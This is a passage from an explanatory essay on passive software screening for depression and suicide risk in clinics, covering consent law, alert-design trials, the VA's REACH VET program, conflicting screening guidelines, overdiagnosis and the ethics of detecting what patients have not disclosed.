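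The GDPR doesn't always require consent to analyse a recording for depression. A clinic can process health data without consent if the processing is necessary for preventive medicine, diagnosis or care, and the people responsible have a duty of professional secrecy. The clinic would have to argue that passive scoring is necessary even though it could give the patient a questionnaire. If it relies on consent instead, the consent must be specific and, for health data, explicit, so agreeing to be recorded for note-taking would not be enough.

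Whichever legal basis it chooses, the clinic has to tell patients about any new purpose before using data it has already collected from them for that purpose. A European clinic whose privacy notice mentioned only note-taking would have to change the notice before scoring any recordings for depression.

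## What follows a flag, and whether patients benefit

Suppose the knee patient has agreed to the analysis, and the program scores the visit above the cut-off. For this flag to help the patient, someone has to see it, ask about the patient's mood, and offer effective treatment if the patient is depressed.

No published study appears to have followed patients through these steps after a passive depression flag. The nearest evidence comes from software that searches medical records for signs of suicide risk. Several American health systems have used such software on patients who never asked for it. Suicide is much rarer than depression, but its urgency gives clinicians a better reason to act on a weak signal, and patients may tolerate more from a suicide-risk program than from a depression program.

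### Getting the doctor to ask

Software can flag a patient before they arrive if it reads old records, but not if it has to score their conversation with the doctor. Canary Speech says its product gives results during the visit, while the doctor can still ask about depression. If the score arrives after the patient has gone home, the clinic has to call them or wait for the next appointment, and a patient who came in for a sore knee may not have one.

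How the flag appears on the screen also matters. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) compared two alert designs in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. When a patient checked in, software used diagnoses, medications, past visits and demographic details to estimate the chance of a suicide attempt in the next 30 days. If the estimate was 2% or more, the record system randomly chose whether the doctor saw a pop-up window or a small notice in a side panel reading "elevated suicide risk score". Of 7,732 visits, 596 (8%) led to an alert.

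Doctors decided to assess suicide risk in 42% of the visits with a pop-up and 4% of those with only the notice, but the records showed an assessment in just 22% of the pop-up visits. A year earlier, with no alert, doctors in the same clinics had documented an assessment in 8% of comparable visits, so a quiet notice seems nearly useless.

The trial was too small to show whether either alert prevented suicide attempts. The software predicted an average risk of a little over 3% within 30 days, which implies about 19 attempts among the 561 patients. The researchers found no attempts or suicidal thoughts in the records. Patients may have gone to other hospitals or told nobody, but the software probably overestimated the risk in these clinics by a wide margin.

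A depression program would interrupt doctors much more often. At the error rates Chen and colleagues found, it would flag 42% of visits, and most of those flags would be wrong. For *Exploring the Perspectives of Pediatric Health Care Providers, Youth Patients, and Caregivers*, Dayal, Yang and colleagues (2025) interviewed clinicians at Johns Hopkins about suicide-risk software for young people. One pediatrician preferred false alarms to missed patients, but warned that people ignore alerts when there are too many. Pop-ups get doctors to ask, but they are only practical for a clinic if the software flags few patients.

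### Flagged patients who were not told

In 2020, two health systems piloted suicide-risk software and deliberately did not tell patients about it. *Patient expectations of and experiences with a suicide risk identification algorithm* (Yarborough, Stumbo and colleagues, 2022) describes both pilots. At one Kaiser Permanente Washington mental health clinic, the software flagged patients in the top 5% for risk who had an upcoming appointment, which prompted the clinician to go through the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a standard set of questions about suicidal thoughts and plans. HealthPartners, in Minnesota and Wisconsin, ran the software monthly on members of a case management program, and case managers called those in the top 2.5% to ask the same questions.

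The researchers interviewed 20 flagged patients from each pilot and 22 patients at a third system, Kaiser Permanente Northwest, which was only considering the software. Of these 62 people, 42 reacted positively at first to the idea of predicting suicide risk from medical records, 12 were ambivalent and 8 were against it. Some supporters had assumed health systems were already doing this. Fifty of the 62 found phone calls to patients at risk acceptable. No one in the pilots reported damage to their relationship with the clinician or case manager.

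These results are encouraging, but we can learn little from them about the knee patient. Most of the flagged patients did not know about the flag, so they found a conversation about suicide acceptable, not necessarily the flag. Most also had reason to expect such a conversation. At the Washington clinic, 16 of the 20 typically filled in a depression questionnaire at every visit, and most of the HealthPartners patients already knew their case manager. Patients strongly preferred to hear about their risk from a therapist they knew, and only a minority were comfortable with a primary care clinician raising it. More than half of the people invited did not take part, usually because they never answered the phone, and they may have felt differently.

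Thirteen people worried that contacting patients could make them anxious or even suggest suicide to them. Yarborough and colleagues respond by citing a review of earlier studies, which found that asking about suicide may reduce suicidal thoughts rather than cause them. The review is good evidence about the effect of asking, but it doesn't cover how patients feel when they learn that a computer picked them out.

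The Johns Hopkins study used a scenario closer to the knee visit. Researchers read nine young patients and one caregiver a story about an adolescent at a medical appointment unrelated to suicide. New software identifies the adolescent as being at high risk without their knowledge. The young interviewees, who were nearly 23 on average, saw some benefit in this, because visits were rushed and mental health was hard to bring up with a stranger. A prompt to the doctor, they said, might help someone too afraid to ask. But they thought explicit consent was essential, and they disliked the idea of a doctor overriding a patient's decision not to talk about mental health. One said that if they came in with a twisted ankle and spent the whole visit on depression, "it'd feel like the doctor's not listening to my problems."

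Of the 45 clinicians who took the survey, 22 saw ethical concerns as a barrier to using the software, including 14 of the 23 psychologists. Some clinicians who were interviewed feared being held responsible for flagged patients they could not reach.

### Three ways to raise the subject

A doctor who sees the flag has to decide what to say. They could ask about mood without mentioning the flag, as doctors did in the pilots: "How are you sleeping with that knee? And how has your mood been?" This takes seconds, and a patient who is fine may think nothing of it. Patients can also choose how to answer. But if a patient replies, "Why do you ask?", an honest doctor has to mention the software after seeming to hide it.

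Patients may well want to know why a clinician is asking. *Attitudes of Patients and Health Professionals Regarding Screening Algorithms* (Oxholm, Christensen et al., 2021) reports interviews in Denmark with nine staff and five patients or potential patients about software that would search hospital records for signs of harmful drinking. All five patients were willing to have their own records searched. Two said their comfort with being asked about alcohol would depend on how the clinician asked, and they wanted to know whether a screening result, routine or suspicion had prompted the question. One had already had a false positive and worried about what another could do to a patient's life. Five people cannot represent patients in general, but it seems ordinary to want to know the reason for such a question.

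Alternatively, the doctor could disclose the flag by saying, "I'm asking about your mood because the software that checks our recordings flagged yours. It's wrong more often than it's right. How have things been?" The patient can then correct a mistaken result. Three of the Danish staff said a reminder would make it easier to ask about drinking because it would give them a valid reason or an excuse, and a doctor who finds depression awkward to raise could use a flag in the same way. But disclosure will worry some patients over a result that means very little, and the doctor often can't say what in the conversation produced it. Patients may also reasonably wonder why the clinic uses software that is usually wrong.

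A clinic could also avoid the problem by giving everyone the PHQ-9, or starting with the two-question PHQ-2. The doctor can then truthfully say that the clinic asks all its patients. Nobody is singled out, and patients know what the clinic is trying to learn. But this is ordinary screening, and the software would matter only for patients it flags who score low on the questionnaire.

Flagged patients who deny symptoms are the hardest to handle well. In the Washington pilot, clinicians were encouraged to ask flagged patients about suicide even if they had just denied suicidal thoughts on the PHQ-9. Asking again is easy to defend when a life may be at stake, but with depression, the doctor would be pressing a patient who has already said no because of software that is often wrong. It seems reasonable for the doctor to ask once, say that help is available, and accept the answer.

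None of these studies compared the effects of the three approaches. If a clinic has already told patients about the analysis, as it should, disclosing the flag takes one more sentence and the clinic gains little by hiding it. Clinics that have not told patients have a stronger motive to hide the flag, because mentioning it would reveal the screening.

### The fear of forced treatment

Of the 62 people Yarborough and colleagues interviewed, 13 feared that a flag could lead to coercive or inappropriate treatment or to legal trouble. Only one of them was also among the 13 who worried about causing anxiety. Some had been involuntarily hospitalized or had police come to their home. One said their first thought would be "what are you going to do to me?"

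A depression flag can start a process that leads to an emergency psychiatric hold, though the flag alone is not grounds for one. American states generally allow a hold only when a person seems to be a danger to themselves or others, or too ill to meet basic needs. After the flag, the doctor gives the knee patient the PHQ-9, whose last question asks about thoughts of death or self-harm. If the patient circles "several days", the doctor has to assess the risk of suicide. Most assessments end with a conversation and perhaps a safety plan, which is a written list of warning signs, ways of coping and people to call. A few end in a hospital. The patient came in about a knee and may not have known that any of this could happen.

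The best evidence on whether flagging increases hospitalization comes from the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), where psychiatric admissions fell slightly among the veterans its program flagged, compared with similar veterans. This is fairly reassuring, but the figures do not separate voluntary from involuntary admissions, so forced ones could have risen while the total fell. Yarborough and colleagues recommend that health systems watch for this kind of harm. A clinic that screens for depression could easily count involuntary admissions and police welfare checks among flagged patients.

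### REACH VET

The VA's REACH VET program is the largest system of this kind. Since 2017 its software has searched veterans' health records every month and listed the 0.1% of patients at each medical center with the highest estimated risk of suicide. The original version used 61 variables, including past suicide attempts, diagnoses, medications and emergency visits. It flagged about 6,700 veterans a month.

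According to GAO's *Veteran Suicide* (2022), a review by the US Congress's audit agency, a coordinator at each center sees the list and has a week to find a suitable clinician for each newly flagged veteran. That clinician then has a week to check the record for gaps in care, contact the veteran, tell them their statistical risk is raised, and discuss what might help. Both document what they did. So the VA requires the disclosure that the 2020 pilots avoided. Clinicians have no script for this conversation. Government Executive's *Inside VA’s yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025) quotes Matthew Miller, who ran the VA's suicide prevention work, as saying it might begin with "you've been identified as being at elevated risk for suicide" and go on to an offer of help. Any help that follows is meant to be voluntary, according to Nextgov's *VA’s AI suicide prevention tools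 aren’t meant to replace clinical interventions* (2025).

The VA had to work to get clinicians to act on flags. In March 2017, clinicians tried to contact only 43% of flagged veterans. By September 2021 they tried to contact 99%, and 89% of those attempts succeeded, according to slides by McCarthy, a VA scientist, in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*. A family practice that bought depression software would probably have no coordinator and no dashboard showing which flags its doctors had ignored.

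It is hard to tell whether the program helps, because people flagged at their worst tend to improve anyway. To account for this, McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, applied the same software to records from 2014 and 2015, when nobody acted on the scores. They compared six-month changes in flagged veterans with those in veterans just below the threshold, and checked whether the difference was larger once the program existed. Flagged veterans completed slightly more appointments and were more likely to get a new safety plan. The share with a documented suicide attempt fell by an extra 5 percentage points.

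That last result is promising but uncertain. The reduction was only 2 points before the researchers adjusted for age and sex, and the result also depends on which attempts staff heard about and recorded.

REACH VET has not been shown to prevent deaths. In *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025) followed veterans for up to two years and found no association between the program and suicide or deaths overall. The two-year estimate was an 8% lower suicide rate, but the data were consistent with anything from 32% lower to 24% higher. They calculated that detecting a 10% difference over one year would require about 1.4 million patients.

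*Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET* found that the software missed 98.1% of veterans who died by suicide, which is unsurprising because it flags only one patient in a thousand. About 0.28% of those it flagged died by suicide within six months. Ronald Kessler, a Harvard researcher who helped design the software, told Government Executive that applying a different model to recently hospitalized veterans would find three times as many people who go on to die by suicide, for the same effort.

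Officials at all seven medical centers that GAO contacted also said they already knew most of the veterans on their lists because those veterans were in care, although GAO found that 76% of flagged veterans had no earlier high-risk flag in their records. Some veterans were listed repeatedly, more than 1,400 of them over 20 times. One official thought the program was most useful for people such as newly diagnosed cancer patients, who were in and out of the hospital but had no contact with mental health staff. These patients resemble the knee patient more than the other flagged veterans do.

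The sharpest public criticism concerned women. *V.A. Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm To Decide Who Gets Extra Help* (2024), an investigation by the nonprofit newsroom The Fuller Project published in The Markup, found that the software gave extra weight to being "divorced and male" or "widowed and male" but not to belonging to any group of women. It also left out military sexual trauma, which about one in three women veterans report when the VA asks. Miller said the VA had considered that variable and dropped it because others predicted suicide better. Those other variables could predict better across a population that is over 90% male and still work badly for women. A new version, in use since June 2025, adds military sexual trauma and partner violence and removes race and ethnicity, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025).

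Staff also need time for the people the software finds. Some VA coordinators told Government Executive that large caseloads and small teams kept them from pursuing veterans who did not respond. Clinicians at Johns Hopkins said that good, accessible mental health care should be in place before anyone turns the flags on. Even a service built to respond quickly can fail to reach people. In *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, a study of people who had enrolled to use a mental health chatbot, 172 triggered a suicide-risk alert. Clinicians reached 73 of them, 44 of whom were already getting mental health support.

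### Official advice on screening for depression

REACH VET does not show whether finding depression earlier improves health. The only randomized evidence on that question comes from trials of questionnaires, and official bodies that have reviewed those trials have reached different conclusions.

| Body | Advice on adults | Date |
|---|---|---|
| US Preventive Services Task Force | Screen all adults, including older people and those who are pregnant or have recently given birth | 2023 |
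| Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care | Do not screen all adults using a questionnaire with a cut-off score | 2025 |
| UK National Screening Committee | Do not screen the adult population systematically | 2020 |

The US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel that advises on preventive care, concluded with moderate certainty that depression screening has a moderate net benefit. It stressed that people who screen positive need a proper diagnosis and access to treatment. It found too little evidence to recommend for or against screening adults for suicide risk.

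The Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care's *Depression in Adults (Update) (2025)* makes a strong recommendation against depression screening, based on very low-certainty evidence. The panel's grading system can justify a strong recommendation on such evidence when a program would certainly use staff time and money and nobody has shown that it helps. The panel also advised against screening in 2013, but that recommendation was weak. The current recommendation does not cover people who have had depression before or whose clinician suspects they have it, and *New guideline emphasizes conversations about mood, mental health between patients and clinicians* (2025) presents talking about mood as the alternative to routine questionnaires.

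One reason the UK National Screening Committee (UK NSC) gave was that nobody knows how well the country currently identifies and manages depression. It also doubted that early action prevents more severe depression later. From May to August 2026, it consulted on a newer review of the evidence. If it accepts the review's conclusion, it will reconsider adult depression screening only if someone proposes the topic through an open call (UK NSC, 2026).

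All three bodies evaluated questionnaires, so a company selling passive software cannot cite the American recommendation as support, and the Canadian one does not strictly apply to the software. But the Canadian reasoning still applies, because the software also uses a cut-off to classify everyone as positive or negative.

### Why they read the trials differently

The American panel relied on a review that pooled eight randomized trials with 10,244 participants. Six to twelve months later, the odds of being depressed were 40% lower in the screened groups. If 20% of unscreened patients were depressed at that point, about 13% of screened patients would be, which would be a large benefit from a short questionnaire.

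But many of these trials gave the screened group extra care as well as a questionnaire. Suppose some clinics get a questionnaire and a nurse who calls depressed patients, checks their medication and arranges therapy, while other clinics get neither. If patients at the first group of clinics do better, the nurse's work may explain the whole difference. Organized follow-up of this kind, known as collaborative care, does improve depression. A 2012 Cochrane review found 79 trials of it.

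Brett Thombs, a Canadian researcher, has raised this objection for years. In 2014 he and his colleagues set three conditions for a trial to count as a test of screening. It must randomize patients before screening, because a trial that enrolls only people who screen positive doesn't measure the effects on everyone else. It must exclude patients who are already diagnosed or in treatment, since screening can't detect new cases among them. And it must offer the same treatment to depressed patients in both groups, however their depression was identified. They found no trial that met all three conditions.

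The Canadian panel's own review, which was similarly strict, found three trials in adults. None showed a benefit, and one closely resembles the knee visit. In that trial (Mallen and colleagues, 2017), English general practices used a computer prompt when patients aged 45 or over came in about osteoarthritis. In half the practices, chosen at random, the prompt told the doctor to ask about depression and anxiety. Over the next year, the 501 patients from those practices reported about 0.3 points more pain on a ten-point scale than the 911 patients from the others. The difference could reflect which patients doctors chose to include, since they used the prompt for 23% of eligible patients in the screening practices and 32% in the others.

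Kronish and colleagues (2020) came closest to testing a flag. They enrolled 1,500 people who had recently had a heart attack or unstable angina and had no history of depression. One group was not screened. In a second, the researchers screened patients and told their primary care doctors about any high score. A third group got the same, plus organized depression treatment. After 18 months, all three groups had the same quality of life and about the same number of days free of depression. Only 71 of the 1,000 screened patients had scored high, so even a good treatment could hardly have changed the average. In the remaining trial, of about 10,000 British military personnel back from Afghanistan, computer screening with tailored advice on getting help made no difference.

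These groups are unusual, and the Canadian panel was right to call the evidence very uncertain. An older meta-analysis, Gilbody, Sheldon and House (2008), covers more ordinary patients. It pooled 16 trials in which clinicians received depression questionnaire results but little or no extra help. When clinicians got every patient's result, high or low, they recognized no more depression than before. In the seven trials that measured patients' depression afterward, it was no better.

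One trial does show a benefit. Leung and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned 462 new mothers in Hong Kong to a screening questionnaire or a nurse's usual assessment, with similar care available to both groups. At six months, 13% of the screened mothers had high depression scores, compared with 22% of the others. The Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care's *Recommendation on instrument-based screening for depression during pregnancy and the postpartum period* still advises against such screening, but more tentatively.

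Defenders of the American position can argue that no sensible clinic would screen patients and then do nothing, so a fair trial should include the follow-up care. Questionnaires find depressed people, and treatment helps many of them. On this view, Thombs's conditions exclude most of the evidence about how screening works in practice. The argument is fair for a health system planning a complete program with nurses and therapists, but weaker for passive software, because the clinic buys only the flag. A clinic with money for collaborative care could also offer it first to the patients it already knows are depressed.

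### Overdiagnosis

A correct diagnosis can also fail to help. Overdiagnosis, unlike a false positive, means finding a real condition that would have caused little trouble if nobody had noticed it. The usual examples come from cancer screening, but depression is a plausible candidate because many episodes end without treatment. Whiteford and colleagues (2013) estimated that 23% of people with untreated major depression recover within three months and 53% within a year.

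Screening probably finds more people with milder depression than ordinary practice does, because people in severe distress are more likely to tell a doctor or look obviously unwell. Those with milder depression may gain less from medication. Fournier and colleagues (2010) pooled data from 718 patients in six antidepressant trials and found little or no advantage over a placebo for mild or moderate depression, but a substantial one for the most severe. Furukawa and colleagues (2018) found no such pattern in Japanese trials, so whether the benefit depends on severity is still disputed.

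The harms to an overdiagnosed patient are side effects from a drug they did not need, appointments they would not otherwise have made, and a diagnosis in their record that may affect insurance or work. The doctor can't tell which patients were overdiagnosed, because when someone recovers after starting an antidepressant, the drug appears to have helped whether or not they needed it.

The argument has limits, because even if 53% recover within a year, the other 47% stay depressed for longer. Some of those people lose jobs or marriages, and a few die. A cautious doctor can reduce overdiagnosis by seeing a mildly depressed patient again in a few weeks before prescribing anything. British guidelines already advise against routinely offering antidepressants as the first treatment for less severe depression. But a second appointment takes more of the doctor's time than a prescription, and a program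 that flags two patients in five would leave less time for it.

### A trial of passive screening

No published trial has tested whether passive depression screening improves patients' health. The Vanderbilt trial compared two alerts for suicide risk and had no randomized group without an alert. The VA evaluations were not randomized. Kintsugi's last study was designed to measure its software's accuracy, which does not establish whether patients benefit.

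A trial to settle whether flags benefit patients would use clinics that already record visits for note-taking. It would exclude patients with known depression and randomly assign the rest to three groups before scoring anyone. In the first group, doctors would see the flags and follow up with a PHQ-9 and an interview. In the second, doctors would not see the flags. The third would get the PHQ-2 and PHQ-9 with no software, because clinics that choose passive screening usually do so instead of asking patients directly. Treatment would be equally available to all three groups. Six to twelve months later, interviewers who did not know which group each patient was in would assess how many people in each group were depressed. The researchers would also count unneeded prescriptions and involuntary admissions, and ask patients whether they still trusted the clinic.

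The trial would have to be very large. At a prevalence of 8%, software with the error rates in Chen and colleagues' study would correctly flag 59 of every 1,000 patients. Suppose doctors would have recognized half of them anyway, and that one in five of the remaining 30 recover because of treatment. Six fewer people per 1,000 would then be depressed. Detecting that drop, from 8% to 7.4%, would take about 31,000 patients in each group, and more if the researchers randomized whole clinics. They could use fewer patients by comparing flagged patients with those in the hidden group whom the software would have flagged.

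Hiding flags creates an ethical problem because the clinic would hold results suggesting that particular patients are depressed and not act on those results. The researchers could avoid this by storing recordings from the hidden-flag group and scoring them only after the follow-up interviews, if the patients had agreed to the storage.

Asking for consent could also affect the results. At Vanderbilt, the ethics board waived consent for a trial of suicide alerts because asking patients to join could have prompted the assessment that the researchers were trying to measure. Similarly, telling patients about a depression trial might lead some of them to mention their mood. The researchers could give all groups the same explanation, so that any effect of being told would be equal across them. The trial would then measure what the flags add when patients know about the software, as they should in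 ordinary use.

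## Detecting what a patient has not chosen to say

A depression flag is hardest to handle when the person has just said they are fine. O'Connell (2026), the chief executive of Canary Speech, which makes Canary Ambient, describes such a case in *Vocal Biomarkers*.

### A new mother at her baby's appointment

In O'Connell's account, a woman brought her first baby for a six-week check with a doctor who had looked after her for five years. She seemed cheerful and said she was doing great. Software that analyzed her voice during the visit gave her its highest possible depression score. When the doctor asked, she could not bring herself to admit to depression. The doctor gently continued to raise the subject, telling her that postpartum depression is common and treatable and that needing help did not make her a failure as a mother. She was embarrassed at first, then began to acknowledge what she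 had been hiding.

This is a company's story about its own product and doesn't show that the software works. O'Connell gives no accuracy figures, mentions no diagnostic interview, and does not say whether anyone had told the woman about the analysis. A company would also naturally pick a visit where its software was right.

A flag would probably be wrong more often than right. *Health care across the first year postpartum and experiences of women* (Hannon, Gartland and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 13.1% of women have depression after giving birth. Kintsugi's voice software has a sensitivity of 74.0% and a specificity of 68.9% for women. At those rates, a clinic that scored 1,000 new mothers would flag 97 of the 131 who were depressed and 270 of the 869 who were not. For every mother like O'Connell's, a doctor would gently doubt nearly three who really were fine. The highest possible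 score is presumably more reliable than one just above the cut-off, though O'Connell does not say by how much.

If the account is entirely true, this is about the best result passive screening could have, because the software was right, the doctor was kind and the woman may get treatment. But that doesn't settle whether it was acceptable to find out this way.

### People in the room who are not patients

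Only the baby had an appointment, though the mother was the doctor's patient on other days. O'Connell also proposes screening people who may have no such connection to the doctor, such as a 65-year-old who drives a 90-year-old parent to an appointment. O'Connell accepts that it isn't the doctor's job to probe the younger person for memory loss, but recommends software that would check both of them for it during an ordinary conversation.

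The driver may have a different doctor, or none. The clinic has no medical history for them and has not agreed to treat them. If the doctor keeps quiet about a positive result, the clinic is withholding a possible warning sign of dementia, but disclosing it means that someone who came to help a parent hears about it from a stranger, perhaps in front of that parent. *Ethical Implications of Alzheimer’s Disease Prediction in Asymptomatic Individuals through Artificial Intelligence* holds that doctors must first find out whether a person wants such a result. It also warns that false positives can lead to overtreatment and invasive tests.

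The case for screening mothers at a baby's visit is stronger, because a mother's depression can affect the baby. The American Academy of Pediatrics has recommended screening at the one-, two-, four- and six-month visits, according to *The role of maternal and child healthcare providers*. But clinics can do this openly. In *Postnatal depression screening in a paediatric primary care setting in Italy*, pediatricians explained the purpose to parents and gave them a leaflet at one visit, and parents filled in a questionnaire in the waiting room at the next.

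Open screening has its own difficulties. In *Development and pilot testing of an adaptable protocol to address postpartum depression*, staff in American pediatric practices said that privacy law made it hard to contact a mother's own doctor, since "Mom is not my patient". In 2018, Michigan began letting pediatric clinics bill a baby's public insurance for screening the mother, but Currie and Malinovskaya (2025), in *Screening for postpartum depression at well child visits*, found that the screening rate was still only 8.8%. Software could easily raise that rate, but it would not get mothers into treatment. Speaking plainly to them seems to help with that. In *Follow-up of Mothers with Suspected Postpartum Depression from Pediatrics Clinics*, mothers were more likely to take a first step toward treatment if pediatric staff had told them clearly that they might be depressed and should see a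 doctor of their own.

### Why people keep depression to themselves

O'Connell groups pride, stigma and lack of awareness together as things that hide illness from doctors. But someone who is ashamed of being depressed does not need the same response as someone who has not noticed it or would rather talk to a sister.

Nondisclosure, or withholding medically relevant information from a clinician, is very common. *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information* (Levy, Scherer and colleagues, 2018) reports two online surveys of American adults, one of 2,011 adults of all ages and one of 2,499 aged 50 or over. In the all-ages sample, 81% had at some time withheld at least one of seven everyday matters, such as a poor diet, skipped medication or disagreement with the doctor's advice, as had 61% of the older sample.

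The same people also answered questions about four more serious matters than those seven: depression, suicidal thoughts, abuse and sexual assault. *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* (Levy, Scherer and colleagues, 2019) reports that, among people who had been depressed, 38% in the all-ages sample and 29% in the older sample had at some time avoided telling a clinician. The table shows the share of withheld things for which people gave each reason.

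| Reason for not telling | Everyday matters, all ages | Everyday matters, 50 and over | Serious matters, all ages | Serious matters, 50 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embarrassment | 61% | 50% | 73% | 71% |
| Not wanting to be judged or lectured | 82% | 64% | 66% | 53% |
| Not wanting a difficult change or treatment | 33% | 35% | 62% | 51% |
| Not wanting it in the medical record | 35% | 31% | 57% | 53% |

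People who withheld serious matters were much more often worried about the consequences, such as having to take medication or having an entry in their record, and a depression flag can lead to both.

The survey asked whether people had "ever" kept something back, so it counts someone who hid their depression once and mentioned it a month later. AJMC's *Most patients have held back the truth from doctors, JAMA results show* quotes a commentator, Elstein, who thought this wording could exaggerate the problem. The survey also pooled the reasons for withholding serious matters, so the reasons for hiding depression alone may differ. People who had not noticed their own depression could not report hiding it.

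Shame is the reason that best fits O'Connell's case. A person who is ashamed may want help and be unable to ask for it. One mother in the Irish study by Hannon and colleagues wrote at six months that she felt "a bit silly to still be struggling". A flag that leads the doctor to ask a tactful question spares such a patient from having to raise the subject, and may help her do what she already wanted to do. But ashamed people also dread exposure, and some would feel worse on learning that software had detected what they were hiding.

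Some patients don't disclose depression because they fear the consequences, and that fear may be justified. For *Disclosure of symptoms of postnatal depression, the perspectives of health professionals*, Chew-Graham, Sharp and colleagues (2009) interviewed 28 British women diagnosed with the condition. The women described deciding consciously whether to tell their family doctor or health visitor, a nurse who visits families with young children. Many feared seeming to be bad mothers, and some feared a referral to social services. One participant in *Experiences of postpartum mental health sequelae among black and biracial women* had a sister whose child was placed in state custody after the sister reported symptoms of postpartum depression and went into the hospital. Another participant admitted answering a depression questionnaire untruthfully because she feared child protective services.

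The doctor in O'Connell's story could truthfully say that depression is treatable, but a doctor who cannot truthfully promise these women that nobody will contact child protective services has no similar reassurance to offer. The women have chosen to stay silent after weighing a risk to their families that they may understand better than the doctor does, and detecting their depression anyway overrides that choice. Chen and colleagues mention concern about losing autonomy among the reasons patients stay silent. That concern is a weak argument for detecting depression without asking patients, because doing so takes away their choice about whether to disclose it.

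People who have not noticed that they are depressed have not decided to hide it, so detecting it does not override their choice. Low mood after a birth is easy to put down to lack of sleep, as one of the British women did. A doctor who raises the possibility of depression gives such a person something to think about, much like pointing out a mole on their back. The only objection here is that the person has not asked to be told.

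Others know they are depressed and prefer not to discuss it with a doctor. In *Why underserved patients do not consult their general practitioner for depression*, some patients at a free clinic in Paris said that talking to people close to them could be enough. Some did not feel close enough to a doctor, and others thought depression was outside a family doctor's work. These are ordinary choices about whom to confide in, although some patients were wrong about what doctors treat. A clinic can correct that by putting up a poster to tell patients that family doctors treat depression.

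Software could give the same score to patients who had said nothing about depression for different reasons. The doctor would have to ask to learn a patient's reason, and a patient who wanted to keep the matter private would by then already be having to deflect questions about it.

### Paternalism and the patient's own wishes

The most obvious argument for detection is beneficence, a doctor's duty to do patients good. A doctor who could have found a treatable depression and did not look has arguably let the patient down. The argument depends on flagging patients leading to better health, which no trial has tested.

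Even if flags help, acting on them against a patient's wishes is paternalism, meaning interference with someone's choices for their own good. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill considers someone about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time for a warning, Mill says, a bystander may pull them back, because the person doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, the bystander should warn them and let them decide, unless they are in no state to think about it.

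In *On Liberty*, Mill argues that a bystander should warn someone about to cross a dangerous bridge but leave the decision to them. A depression flag also indicates a risk, so by the same reasoning the doctor should tell the patient about it and leave the rest to them. This is a decent argument for mentioning a flag once it exists, but it doesn't justify producing one secretly, because the bystander learned of the danger by looking at the bridge, not by examining the person crossing it.

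Supporters of detection can reply that depression keeps people from thinking clearly about getting help. It can make them feel hopeless, worthless and too tired to make a phone call. On this view, a patient's silence may be a symptom, and a doctor's prompt can restore the patient's ability to choose.

Hannon and colleagues asked first-time mothers three months after the birth whether they could talk to their doctor about what troubled them. Among women with symptoms of anxiety or depression, 6.2% said there was no point because the doctor could not fix their problems, compared with 1.9% of all the women. Another reason for keeping quiet was worry that the doctor would think they weren't coping, which 11.2% of women with symptoms gave, compared with 2.3% overall. For *Suffering in Silence*, Bell, Franks and colleagues surveyed 1,054 California adults by phone about reasons for not telling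 a primary care doctor about depression. HCPLive's *Survey finds obstacles to discussing depression with primary care physicians* reports that people with moderate to severe symptoms tended to endorse the most reasons.

A prompt from someone else can help. *A Thematic Analysis of Stigma and Disclosure for Perinatal Depression* examined an online forum where women wrote about depression during pregnancy or after giving birth. Half of those who had not told a health professional when they first posted later reported seeking help after other members urged them to. One wrote that she "just needed someone else to tell me to do it".

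But these women had chosen to tell the forum. Most of the Irish mothers with symptoms did not give hopelessness or fear of seeming unable to cope as a reason for silence, and as a group they saw their doctors more often than other mothers did. Depression makes it harder for some people to speak up, but they can still decide whether to, and a doctor can't assume that a particular patient's silence is caused by the illness.

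A doctor can also prompt a patient without software, by asking directly. Only about half of the Irish mothers who saw a doctor in the first three months said the doctor had asked directly whether they felt depressed or low, and by the end of the year the figure was 14%. Some people will also write down what they won't say aloud. The British mothers were recruited through a mailed depression questionnaire, and women who avoided the subject with a health visitor had returned it. Elstein likewise suggested an "impersonal survey instrument" as a remedy for nondisclosure.

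The mother in O'Connell's story may have been glad that her doctor persisted. Her later acknowledgment is some evidence of that, but people also give in to a doctor who keeps asking. A clinic could ask patients beforehand, at a calm moment, "If you tell me you're fine and the software suggests otherwise, would you like me to ask again?" A woman who says yes has authorized the second question, so asking it is no longer paternalistic.

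### What an observant doctor notices

Defenders of passive screening compare it to a doctor noticing that a patient sounds low, and doctors and nurses do read patients' voices without permission. One British family doctor told Chew-Graham and colleagues about hoping to pick up postnatal depression with "antennae", and a health visitor noticed "any kind of flatness". In *It's so scary, and you're so alone with it*, a study of suicide risk in primary care, a physician described being wary when a patient joked that his toe hurt enough to make him kill himself. A medical assistant in the same study paid attention to tone and body language as well as words.

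Software also differs from a doctor in scale. A doctor listens closely to some patients on some days, whereas software can score everyone at every visit, including the spouses and drivers who accompany patients. This has an advantage, because doctors do not spread their attention evenly, as the study of racial bias in the Puget Sound recordings found. But it also means that patients cannot see a doctor about a knee without being screened for depression. The best model tested by Chen and colleagues also flagged many people, most of them wrongly, and a doctor who voiced as many suspicions would soon seem more tactless than observant.

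Another difference is that a doctor's passing impression tends to fade unless the doctor writes it down, while a score is recorded from the start. If the clinic keeps the audio, it can also run a newer program on the recording later. The clinic could reduce this difference by promptly deleting the audio and any score that a conversation did not confirm.

Human intuition can be as hard to inspect as a neural network. The health visitor who noticed flatness called it "a difficult thing to explain" and said you could just tell. Sometimes a doctor can be more specific and say, "You sounded flat when you mentioned the holiday," and the patient can answer that they have a cold. Software that finds its own patterns in sound often gives the doctor nothing so specific to pass on. When the intuition is a clinician's, the patient can at least question the clinician, who can change their mind during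 the conversation.

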